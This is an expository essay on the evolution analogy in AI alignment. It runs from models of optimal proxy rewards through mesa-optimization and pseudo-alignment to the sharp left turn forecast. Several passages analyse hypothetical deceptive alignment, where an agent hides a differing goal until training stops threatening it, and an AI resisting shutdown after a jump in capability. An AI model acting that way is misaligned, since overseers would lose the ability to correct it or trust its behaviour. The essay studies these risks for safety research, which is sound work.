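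These models describe what selection would favor under stated assumptions, but the history of human motives may have been messier. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticized Robson's scenarios for ignoring useful distinctions from other evolutionary research. The models establish that a taste for food can be better than a bare wish for descendants, but not that any particular human taste is the best possible.

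### Happiness as a signal with a limited range

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, considered a different limit. In their model, happiness is an instrument for comparing options, with limited range and precision like any other instrument. Happiness must lie between 0 and 1, and a person can't rank two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some threshold ε.

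Suppose a gatherer has two plans that bring in 9 and 10 kilograms of fruit on average, though luck typically shifts the harvest by 2 kilograms either way. She can't detect differences in expected happiness below 0.05. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 at 100 kilograms, the plans would differ by 0.01 and she couldn't rank them. If it jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilograms, the better plan would make her happy 60% of the time and the worse plan 40%, a difference of 0.2 that she could easily detect.

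This is the general solution in Rayo and Becker's model:

happiness = 1 if the harvest reaches the benchmark, and 0 otherwise

As ε shrinks, the best benchmark approaches the expected harvest from the best available choice. The all-or-nothing form depends on extreme happiness having no physical drawbacks. If extremes do have drawbacks, the best function can be a smooth S-shaped curve that is steep near the benchmark.

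The benchmark also has to move. If the season improves and the gatherer's plans now bring 19 and 20 kilograms, both clear the old mark nearly every time and she can't tell them apart. Where conditions persist from one day to the next, yesterday's harvest helps to predict today's. Where everyone nearby shares the same weather, other people's harvests help too. In one version of the model the best benchmark is

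own harvest yesterday + (others' average today − others' average yesterday)

People with this kind of happiness get used to success and mind falling behind their neighbors. Only the unpredictable part of each harvest affects their happiness, so their average happiness stays the same however much they gather.

Such a person aims to do better than expected, a goal even further from fitness than food. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson extended this work to people's habit of overestimating how happy their choices will make them, and argued that the habit may solve an evolutionary design problem.

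### The best reward for a given learner

Economists typically model agents as choosing by comparing expected utilities. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead modeled the organism as a reinforcement learner. They considered Ackley and Littman's simulation close to their own aims but thought it lacked a theoretical framework, so they began with a definition.

Choose a learner, a collection of environments, and a fitness function *F* that gives a score to a whole life history *h*. Then let the learner live many lives with each possible reward function *r*. The optimal reward function is

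arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

which means the one that produces the highest average fitness, where the average covers both the environments and the chance events within each life. The learner never sees *F*. It tries to collect reward, and the fitness score comes from outside.

The candidates include a reward function equal to fitness, so the optimal reward, which is by definition the best candidate, can't do worse than that one. Experiments were needed to find out whether other rewards would do better, and by how much.

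The main example is a hungry and thirsty agent on a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between lives but stay fixed within a life, which lasts 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average.

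The agent learns by a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after each step it adjusts the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

Here α is the learning rate, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available there. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so the agent valued a reward one step later at 99% of the same reward received immediately.

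An agent rewarded only for eating has trouble learning that drinking is useful. Drinking brings no immediate reward, so its estimated value can rise only after the agent has drunk, crossed the grid and eaten before thirst returned, often enough for the value of the meal to spread back along the route. If the food is in a neighboring corner, it is at least five moves from the water, and the agent has at most a 59% chance of arriving without thirst. If the food is in the opposite corner, the chance is at most about 35%.

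Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each giving one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row shows a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty as well as hungry. A drink lasts about ten steps, so it saves a hungry agent about 0.4 in penalties, less than the reward for a single meal. The agent learns to go back and forth between food and water.

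Many reward functions beat the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value improved on having no penalty. With some other reward functions, the agent was thirsty much less of the time but ate too seldom.

Part of what makes a reward good has little to do with needs such as water. Rewarding a meal and giving zero for everything else worked very badly, even compared with other rewards based only on fitness. Singh and colleagues suggest that a slightly negative reward for hunger helps because the learner's estimates start near zero. Actions it has tried then look worse than actions it hasn't, so it explores more. This advantage depends on how the learner works and might disappear with a different learner.

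In another experiment, Singh and colleagues found something like play. The agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less while a box was half open, so the agent kept opening empty boxes and had already learned to open them when food appeared.

The gap was largest in a foraging experiment that Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2010. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors, and the bird can't see the new worm until it gets there. The bird plans ahead using a model of the world that it builds from experience, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. Its reward was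 a weighted sum of eating and novelty, where the novelty of an action was

1 − 1/*c*

with *c* the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same place.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 60.5 |
| Best mixture: 0.147 for eating, 0.989 for novelty | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms did worse than one given no reward, because it expected food where it had found food before and got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, which led the bird to explore the corridors systematically.

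The search for a good reward function succeeded by its criterion, which was worms, even though the successful bird cared more about novelty. A proxy can be the best design for a limited agent, a point that Hubinger and colleagues made informally in 2019, so finding one doesn't show that the process behind it failed. Likewise, people's desire for sweetness, status or novelty is not enough to show that natural selection did a poor job.

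This supports the weak form of the evolution argument, because even an ideal search can produce an agent whose goal differs from the search criterion, and searching harder wouldn't necessarily remove the difference. But it doesn't by itself support the strong form, because in the conditions for which these proxies were best, they served the criterion better than pursuing it directly would have.

### More capable agents and changed environments

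In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer. They returned to the bird and the three corridors, but let the bird see the worm and varied how many moves ahead it could plan. From some positions, it needed to look eight moves ahead to reach a reward for eating.

A bird that couldn't plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. With foresight of eight moves or more, a reward only for eating was already optimal. In between, adding a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as two more moves of foresight did. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from goals different from its designer's.

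Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, the best *y* is zero if the agent reads its signals correctly. They show that an agent that fully understands the world does best with the goal "maximize the expected number of your descendants". It does strictly worse if it also attaches utility to food and sex. The argument that proxies are good design therefore weakens as agents become more capable.

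Still, an agent doesn't automatically lose a proxy it no longer needs. Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each level of foresight, but a bird that kept the novelty-heavy reward after learning to see distant worms would still have a reason to explore empty corridors. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that culture fluctuates faster than evolution can follow, which would let human understanding grow much faster than inherited drives can change.

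Greater understanding can even help an agent defeat the purpose of its reward. In Rayo and Becker's model, a person who realizes that today's success raises tomorrow's benchmark might hold back to be happier later. This works only if the benchmark responds strongly enough to past results, and it fails if people judge themselves by what they could have achieved.

An optimal reward is, by definition, guaranteed to give good results only on average over the environments used to choose it. Sorg and colleagues tested whether a reward that encouraged an agent to avoid places where its predictions kept failing would carry over to a new environment. They tuned the reward for a grid with a dark room where the agent couldn't tell its exact position, then tried it in a grid with a powerful fan that blew the agent away from its food.

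| Agent in the windy grid | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.034 |
| Reward tuned in the dark-room grid | 0.078 |
| Reward tuned in the windy grid | 0.081 |
| Best possible | 0.083 |

The transferred reward did almost as well as one made for the new grid. But the two grids were similar, and in both the right response was to walk around the difficult spot. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

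A change to the environment can be harmless if it breaks the link between drinking and eating, but harmful if it breaks the link between relieving hunger and fitness. Suppose that thirst no longer prevented the agent in the hungry-thirsty grid from eating. Its reward function gives the highest value, 1.0, for being fed and thirsty, so it would probably learn to stay at the food and ignore the water, which would also maximize its fitness. Suppose instead that a sham food next to the water relieved hunger but added nothing to fitness. The agent would learn to eat the sham food, and the better it learned, the less fit it would become. Diet drinks and contraception resemble the sham food.

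A process that kept adjusting the reward could eventually correct this. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulation of learners in a world where the behavior needed for survival may change over time. But natural selection takes generations to make such corrections, while a new food or contraceptive can spread within a single lifetime.

Based on their model, Samuelson and Swinkels advise people to treat strong feelings as evidence about what used to be good for them, so unease about a business deal deserves some weight. They also advise resisting a feeling when the world has clearly changed, as with the urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter.

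## The example enters AI safety and gets its name, 2007 to 2019

Most people who worried about AI met the idea through Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than the economists' models of appetite, which few of them read. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained evolution to general readers in a series of blog essays in November 2007. The essays are more about biology and human motives than machines, but they supplied most of the examples that writers on AI still use.

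### Yudkowsky's essays on a designer without foresight

In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky argues that nothing in nature decides which genes ought to spread. A gene becomes more common because of its own effects. Each breeding population evolves separately, so foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes. Selection produced only a liking for calories, whereas an engineer would have built taste buds that measure what the body lacks, making lettuce taste delicious to anyone short of vitamins.

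The human eye shows the same lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells sit behind their nerves, which pass back through the retina and leave a blind spot. Turning the cells around would help only if the nerves changed too. No single mutation does both, and an animal with only one of the changes would be blind.

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky separates an adaptation's cause from its shape and its consequences. The cause of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that make the animal want more of what it just ate. Its consequences today may include eating too much chocolate and going on fewer dates. Only the shape exists in the living person. Similarly, a toaster's designer meant it to make toast, but the toaster itself has no such intention and won't reshape itself to fit a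 whole loaf.

Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutionary Psychology* explains why people make this mistake about brains but rarely about toasters, which have no purposes of their own. Natural selection designed both bees and humans, but humans also make designs and plans, so a human brain has intentions as well as an evolutionary history. This is close to the later idea of a mesa-optimizer, though the essay doesn't apply it to AI.

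One of Yudkowsky's favorite pieces of evidence is a study in which Canadian adults estimated how much parents would grieve for children who died at different ages. If parental grief tracked a child's chances of reproducing, the estimates should have followed how those chances change with age among Canadian children. According to *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, they instead followed the pattern for the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. Yudkowsky concludes that parents care about children for their own sake, even subconsciously. The participants were judging imagined deaths, so the study is better evidence of how people expect parents to grieve than of how parents actually grieve.

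*Thou Art Godshatter* asks why selection didn't produce creatures that cared only about spreading their genes. In such a species, a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, and then kill herself. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle, provided it is born knowing a lot about what helps reproduction.

Yudkowsky's explanation for why humans don't have reproduction as their explicit goal is partly historical. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Natural selection can't redesign a brain all at once, and adding planning to the existing reward system was a much smaller change than rebuilding it around reproduction. Yudkowsky describes the result as one goal that "splintered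 into a thousand shards of desire".

### Optimization daemons

The general warning about AI followed about nine years later in *Optimization daemons*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. The page used "daemon" for an optimizer that emerges when another process optimizes a system hard enough. Its standard example was humans, as daemons of natural selection. The LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016 and cites a similar idea in a message that Wei Dai sent to a mailing list on 31 December 2003.

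Arbital describes human history in two stages. At first, brains spread because they pursued goals that correlated well with reproduction. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew rapidly, and their circumstances changed so much that the correlation no longer held. The same thing might happen inside an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human breadth of ability. In Arbital's example, an AGI heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems, and a daemon takes over, pursuing a goal that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

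To prevent this, Arbital wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever optimization takes place:

- The optimization is too weak to produce a daemon.
- The possible solutions are too simple to include one. Arbital guesses that this holds for three-layer networks without feedback loops and with under a trillion neurons.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid building other reasoning systems.
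- Any reasoning systems it does build share all its goals and safety properties.

A short summary of the idea, quoted by asksathvik in *AI systems as Optimization daemons*, predicts a new optimizer that "probably isn't perfectly aligned with the fitness criterion". "Probably" makes this claim stronger than the weak form of the evolution argument, but an imperfect match is still far from the catastrophic gap in the strong form. Arbital grants that humans turned out more humane than natural selection, but says an AI's daemons would not be likely to do the same, because the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The human example isn't the basis for this pessimism and, if anything, is evidence against it.

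Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017. She asked in one whether daemons are a problem for ideal agents, and proposed in the other that very efficient agents would have an "anti-daemon immune system".

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the word "daemon", objecting that it had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and so encouraged people to imagine machines as human. Their own terms caught on, though the human example stayed in use. *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, lists "optimization daemons" as an earlier name for the same topic.

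### Optimizers, bottle caps and two kinds of objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A chess program that considers possible moves, follows each a few turns ahead and scores the resulting positions fits the definition well.

A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching through alternatives, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are similar, since training has made them accurate without making them search for anything. The paper says that most organisms don't search either, and that plants merely carry out rules of thumb that natural selection had already produced.

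During training, the learning algorithm searches through possible settings of a network's weights, so it is an optimizer, called the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it. This differs from Arbital's picture of an AGI losing control of one of its parts, and it ties the worry more closely to ordinary machine learning.

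A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the criterion it actually uses in its search. Its behavioral objective is the one it appears to pursue. The paper defines this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what reward an agent might be seeking from its behavior.

Everything has a behavioral objective, if only a trivial one. For a bottle cap, it could be "score 1 for doing exactly what a bottle cap does, and 0 otherwise". Parker's dung flies have a more informative one, since their timing comes close to maximizing the rate at which they fertilize eggs. But neither the cap's behavior nor the flies' timing is evidence of a search, and a system that doesn't search has no mesa-objective. An observer in an ancient human camp might likewise have inferred that people were maximizing their surviving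 descendants, when they were choosing among ways to get food or respect.

The paper also distinguishes outer alignment, the match between what the programmers intend and the base objective, from inner alignment, the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Yudkowsky's *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* contains a good example of an outer alignment failure. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs got hens that pecked their rivals to death, because bullying was one way to lay more eggs than a neighbor. The breeders wanted productive farms but had measured individual hens. When researchers instead bred from the best groups of hens, over six generations average survival rose from 160 to 348 days and egg mass per bird rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms.

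Natural selection had no programmers with intentions of their own, so the human example can illustrate only an inner failure. Developers who choose the wrong measure, as the breeders did, face an additional problem.

### The formula and the red doors

Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship between the objectives in a pair of equations. With *B* for the base objective and *M* for the mesa-objective, they are

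selected θ = arg max over θ of E[*B*(π(θ))]

π(θ) = arg max over π of E[*M*(π | θ)]

As before, θ stands for the network's weights. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. E means the average over the situations that come up, and "arg max" means the choice that maximizes the quantity that follows. *M*(π | θ) is policy π's score on the mesa-objective contained in the weights θ.

In practice, the second equation applies first. An agent with weights θ considers the available policies and follows the one that scores best on its own objective, *M*. The first equation is then used to compare agents by how well their policies score on the base objective, *B*. Because *B* measures only behavior, two agents with different objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training.

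In the paper's imaginary maze, every door in training is red. Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes, each with one door and nothing else red, and every agent always gets what it wants. The base objective gives a score of 1 for reaching the door. One agent wants to reach doors, another wants to reach red things, and a third wants to reach the center of the maze, where the door is in a tenth of the mazes.

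| What the agent wants | All training doors red | One training maze has a blue door and a red chair | Half of the new mazes have blue doors and red chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach a door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To reach something red | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| To reach the center | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training on the red-door mazes eliminates the third agent but can't distinguish between the first two. If one blue door is added, the agent that seeks doors scores slightly higher than the agent that seeks red things, so a perfect arg max would select it. Real training might not, because the scores differ by only one part in a thousand. In the new mazes, the agent that seeks red things fails half the time, even though it navigates as skillfully as before.

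The paper calls an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the base objective on the training data but not in all the conditions it might meet, and robustly aligned if it matches everywhere. It argues that most agents that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because many objectives fit any limited set of training data but only a few of those would fit everywhere. This claim is about what usually happens, so it supports more than the weak form. But counting the possible objectives doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. A training method strongly biased toward the right kind of objective could find it even if the wrong ones vastly outnumbered it.

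Another example in the paper shows that the information needed to pick the right objective can be present without being used. A lamp can be turned on only by pressing a button, and it lights ten seconds later. The reward arrives with the light, so its timing shows that the reward is for the light rather than the press. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can, so training that judges only their actions can't distinguish them. Birth likewise comes nine months after sex, but before contraception a desire for sex led to much the same behavior as a desire for children would have.

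### Why selection might produce a planner

Whether training will produce a mesa-optimizer at all is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search helps when situations vary too much for rules prepared in advance to cover. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but planning seems to have helped humans survive on the savanna.

They illustrate the point with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. The base optimizer has *P* bits to spend, and the agent will face *N* situations that each need a different response. Building an agent that can do *x* bits of its own searching costs *f*(*x*) bits. The remaining bits go into preparing responses, divided among all *N* situations, while the agent can bring its full *x* bits to each one. The best *x* is therefore the one that maximizes

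(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose that *P* is 100 bits and *f*(*x*) is √*x*. With two situations, an agent that does no searching gets 50 bits for each, and the best searching agent gets 50.5. With ten situations, the figures are 10 and 12.5. With twenty, they are 5 and 10, and the base optimizer uses all 100 bits to make the agent a good searcher.

In this model, plants follow simple rules because selection is spread over so many circumstances, while humans can work out what to do when something new happens. The model leaves out a great deal, including any reason for the searcher's goal to match what the base optimizer selects for. It also assumes that each situation needs a completely different response, although in practice many overlap.

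Evolution was also under a pressure toward planning that is absent in deep learning. Natural selection can shape the brain only through DNA, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls an information funnel. A genome may be too small to list the right response to every situation, but it can still contain instructions for building a brain that searches. The paper therefore acknowledged in 2019 one of the differences between evolution and deep learning that critics later pressed, although it also mentioned pressures toward search that do apply to neural networks, such as a general bias toward simple solutions.

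### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment in human terms

Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways for an agent with the wrong objective to score well in training, and illustrate them mainly with cleaning robots. Most of these categories also have plausible human examples, although Hubinger and colleagues don't sort human drives into them.

Proxy alignment occurs when an agent pursues something connected with the base objective. In what the paper calls side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy directly advances the base objective. For example, a robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors makes them clean, but given the chance, it would scatter the dust and sweep again. The desire for sex worked similarly before contraception, because satisfying it led directly to pregnancies.

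The causation can also run the other way, which the paper calls instrumental alignment. A robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean floors, until it discovers that it can use the soil in a potted plant instead. Similarly, if people want security in old age and live in a society where only grown children provide it, they will have children for that security, and may have fewer once the state pays pensions.

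In the general case, a third thing can cause both. Ripe fruit, for example, provides the sweet taste people want and the energy that used to raise fitness, whereas an artificial sweetener provides only the taste.

Approximate alignment is harder to find in humans. An agent is approximately aligned when its objective is nearly the same as the base objective, but it can't represent the base objective exactly. The best candidate may be love of close family, since inclusive fitness also gives weight to children and siblings. Yet people can love adopted children as much as biological ones, and few lose interest in a niece on learning that she isn't genetically related. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, Alexander says he wants children but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He suspects that liking children is just another proxy, perhaps a more robust one than the sex drive.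 This seems the better explanation, because even an approximate desire to spread one's genes should make sperm donation attractive.

In suboptimality alignment, the agent behaves well because of some mistake or limitation. For example, a robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence cleans diligently because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and stops when it learns otherwise. In a less contrived case, an agent knows only a simple, harmless way of achieving its goal, and later discovers a complicated, harmful one. The human desire for pleasure may fit this case. For most of history, people could get intense pleasure only from things like food, sex and company, which tended to help them reproduce. As they learned more chemistry, they discovered stronger drugs, and some of those drugs displaced food, sex and company, even though the desire itself hadn't changed.

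These categories matter for AI because they call for different remedies. More varied training might expose an agent that wants red things instead of doors. It would help less with an agent that behaves well only because it hasn't yet thought of something, since that agent could change its behavior as it learned more, even if the outside world stayed the same.

### The child who stubs a toe

The paper argues that training can settle on a proxy, even though it scores agents on the base objective, because a proxy saves the agent work. An agent with only the base objective has to figure out which of its options will promote that objective every time it acts. If the base optimizer has already given it a suitable proxy, it can skip this step and spend its effort on better plans. The paper describes the base optimizer as computing part of the answer in advance.

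It describes a child who cares only about spreading genes. To see any reason not to stub a toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that reasoning, because selection, through the deaths and injuries of earlier animals, has already favored a dislike of pain that usually helps reproduction.

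Samuelson and Swinkels had made a similar point about appetites and supported it with a model. The paper predicts more generally that, in machine learning, a more complicated environment increases both the work a proxy saves and the number of possible proxies. Rewarding an AI for quick computation might therefore discourage it from searching, but if it searched anyway, the same pressure might encourage it to use a proxy. Training can favor a proxy that is imperfectly connected to the base objective, as long as the connection is stable enough.

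The paper gives another reason that applies particularly to humans. Early people would have needed an inborn model of DNA and everything that affects its spread to want inclusive fitness as such, because they could not have learned it from anything they observed. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to what people sense. The paper presents this as a difference between evolution and machine learning. An AI trained on text might read an accurate description of its own training objective, so the comparison with humans may make giving an AI the right goal seem harder than it is.

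Alexander explains it more simply, as a mindless process keeping the first objective that works reasonably well. In his account and Yudkowsky's, the problem comes from the crudeness or history of selection, so a better training process might avoid it. The stubbed-toe example suggests that even an excellent process could select proxies when its agents have limited time to think. Experiments by Sorg and colleagues support this, since a bird with limited foresight benefited from a desire for novelty and one with enough foresight did not.

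More training might also help. The paper suggests that an agent could first become good at pursuing proxies and only later pursue the base objective, because doing so requires it to understand more about how its actions lead to results. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness maximizers.

But an agent can learn what the base objective is without adopting it, as humans have. In deceptive alignment, the paper's most worrying scenario, the agent also has a motive to hide that its own objective is different. It realizes that training will change its objective if it scores poorly, so it pursues the base objective until the threat has passed. Humans aren't an example of this, because selection doesn't change the desires of a living person who has too few children. People have therefore had no reason to pretend to value fitness.

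### What the 2019 paper claimed for evolution

Hubinger and colleagues introduce humans cautiously. They write that selection favors inclusive fitness "to a first approximation", that humans "tend not to" place explicit value on how common their alleles are, and that a decision not to have children is a "possible example" of doing poorly by evolution's objective. In a footnote, they offer the example as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They use the analogy to explain the key concepts and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They add that evolution is more complicated than their account of it and that more careful arguments come later.

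Those later arguments also use evolution. Plants and humans illustrate when search helps, DNA illustrates the information funnel, and the imaginary child illustrates why proxies are useful. In each case the paper also gives a reason that doesn't depend on biology, so a critic who rejects the human example still has to answer the argument about limited computation. These reasons are theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. It calls its conclusions speculative and says that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

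Later summaries often dropped the caution. Rice and colleagues conclude that humans are "mesa-optimizers of natural selection" because natural selection is an optimization process that produced humans, and humans are themselves optimizers. The conclusion follows if humans are optimizers in the required sense, but Rice and colleagues assert this without arguing for it.

### Whether humans meet the definition

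Humans certainly search some of the time. Someone planning a journey may imagine several routes and choose the quickest. Alexander gives the more extreme example of Jacob Falkovich, who listed the women he wanted to date in a spreadsheet that added up their good qualities. This search had an explicit objective, although part of it ran on a computer and he presumably chose the criteria just for this search.

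Much of what people do involves no such search. In *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, Alexander contrasts ordinary breathing with breathing in people with Ondine's curse, a rare disorder that removes the automatic drive to breathe. He says a patient has to reason that oxygen is necessary and then decide to take each breath, and often dies on falling asleep. Alexander treats the patient as an example of fitness maximizing. It would be more accurate to say the patient plans in order to survive, since nothing in the story suggests an interest in genes. He places hunger between the two extremes, since it supplies a goal but the person still has to work out that there is food in the fridge.

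So "adaptation executor" and "mesa-optimizer" can both describe the same person. Selection left people with hunger, and people search for ways to satisfy it.

It is harder to check whether humans meet the requirement of explicitly representing an objective. The paper refers to "the objective function stored in the human brain", as if there were just one, without describing how the brain stores it. A taste bud linked to reward circuits helps make people want things, but it isn't obviously a formula for scoring plans. When someone chooses between two jobs, the brain may use a stable measure of value, which would clearly fit the definition, or it may construct a preference from whatever comes to mind, which would not clearly fit.

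Hubinger and colleagues write that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its behavior, as one that tends to move toward a predictable set of outcomes from many starting points. A hungry person in a town with plenty of food would qualify, since the person usually ends up fed. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl would also qualify, though it would not be useful evidence about misaligned goals.

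If humans meet the 2019 definition, even if only when they plan deliberately, they prove that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that searches for another. If they fail the definition because they have no explicit objective, they can't prove that mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective exist. They would still show that a selection process can produce capable creatures whose behavior stops serving the selection criterion when conditions change, which may be worrying enough.

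In either case, the proof comes from a process that never tested people's desires in a world with reliable contraception. Developers can look for situations in which the wrong objective would lead to the wrong behavior, and Hubinger and colleagues discuss training on such situations as a possible remedy. They warn that this remedy becomes exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complicated, if training finds simpler objectives more easily. The number of possible descriptions grows exponentially with length, from about a thousand shorter than 10 bits to about a billion shorter than 30. But one well-chosen situation can rule out many objectives at once, as a single blue door does for every objective that depends on the door being red.

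## The forecast of a sharp left turn and the reply from lifetime learning, 2021 to 2023

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used humans mainly as an example to explain their concepts. In 2022, two researchers at MIRI used the same example as evidence for the strong form of the evolution argument, that trained AI will by default have goals catastrophically far from those its makers intended. Critics answered that natural selection was the wrong process to compare with AI training, and that the learning in one person's brain from birth onward was a better comparison.

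### Two forecasts from MIRI

Yudkowsky's version appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. In point 16, he argues that even hard training on an exact loss function doesn't give an AI the lasting goal of minimizing that loss. His evidence is humans, the only case he knows of in which an outer process of optimization has produced general intelligence. He expects the same result from AI training because a search with limited resources settles on the first solutions that do well, and he thinks those will pursue something other than minimizing the loss.

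In point 15, Yudkowsky expects that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities could break many of the conditions its makers rely on at about the same time, as he thinks happened with humans. By his reckoning, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and it didn't immediately turn people's desires away from reproductive fitness. That happened later, in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection, as people acquired contraception and much other technology, reflected more on themselves, and took more of their aims from culture.

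Elsewhere in the list, he explains why abilities should carry over to new situations better than goals do, with an argument that does not depend on evolution. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct a goal that differs from the intended one only outside the training cases, because such a goal causes no failures during training.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to a predicted event in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its alignment doesn't. Soares compares this with the evolution of apes into humans. The apes ate because they were hungry, and couldn't have eaten for the sake of inclusive fitness because they couldn't reason about it. Humans can reason about it, but they still eat for pleasure and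 have invented condoms.

Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its AI pursues the objectives it receives in many simulated games, lets certain characters remove it from play, and answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI's trained habit of judging situations accurately still works, but its trained willingness to accept shutdown doesn't. Soares argues that AI systems can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks, so training draws very different systems toward similar abilities, but nothing comparably strong draws them toward their makers' goals. He adds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down.

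This forecast is hard to test in advance. Soares says that a language model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and admits that people who doubt the forecast will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Because he gives so little weight to the behavior of existing AI, his argument depends more on the human example.

Yudkowsky predicted that readers would look for reasons why the example doesn't carry over to gradient descent, and advised suspicion of anyone who ignored the only known case. A commenter on Soares's essay argued instead that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so the human example can't show which proposals will fail unless someone examines the differences. The commenter also asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing intelligence.

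### Programmers in the place of evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had made a similar comparison a year earlier, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021). He rejects a picture of how AGI will be created in which people write an automated search, the search does most of the design work, and its product then thinks without further help from the search. Evolution and the brain fit this picture, because a person can work through a hard question without any further evolution.

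Byrnes doubts that people will build AGI this way, because automated search suits only programs that take little compute to run, so that the search can test millions of versions, and that are too complicated for anyone to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm meets neither, since running it once may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and it rests on fairly simple principles. Engineers therefore write the learning algorithm themselves and leave the complicated part to it. Byrnes notes that engineers also built flying machines by studying flight rather than by breeding generations of prototypes.

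He proposes a different set of pairings:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that people write to train and run an agent |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Natural selection has no row of its own here, because engineers have taken over its job.

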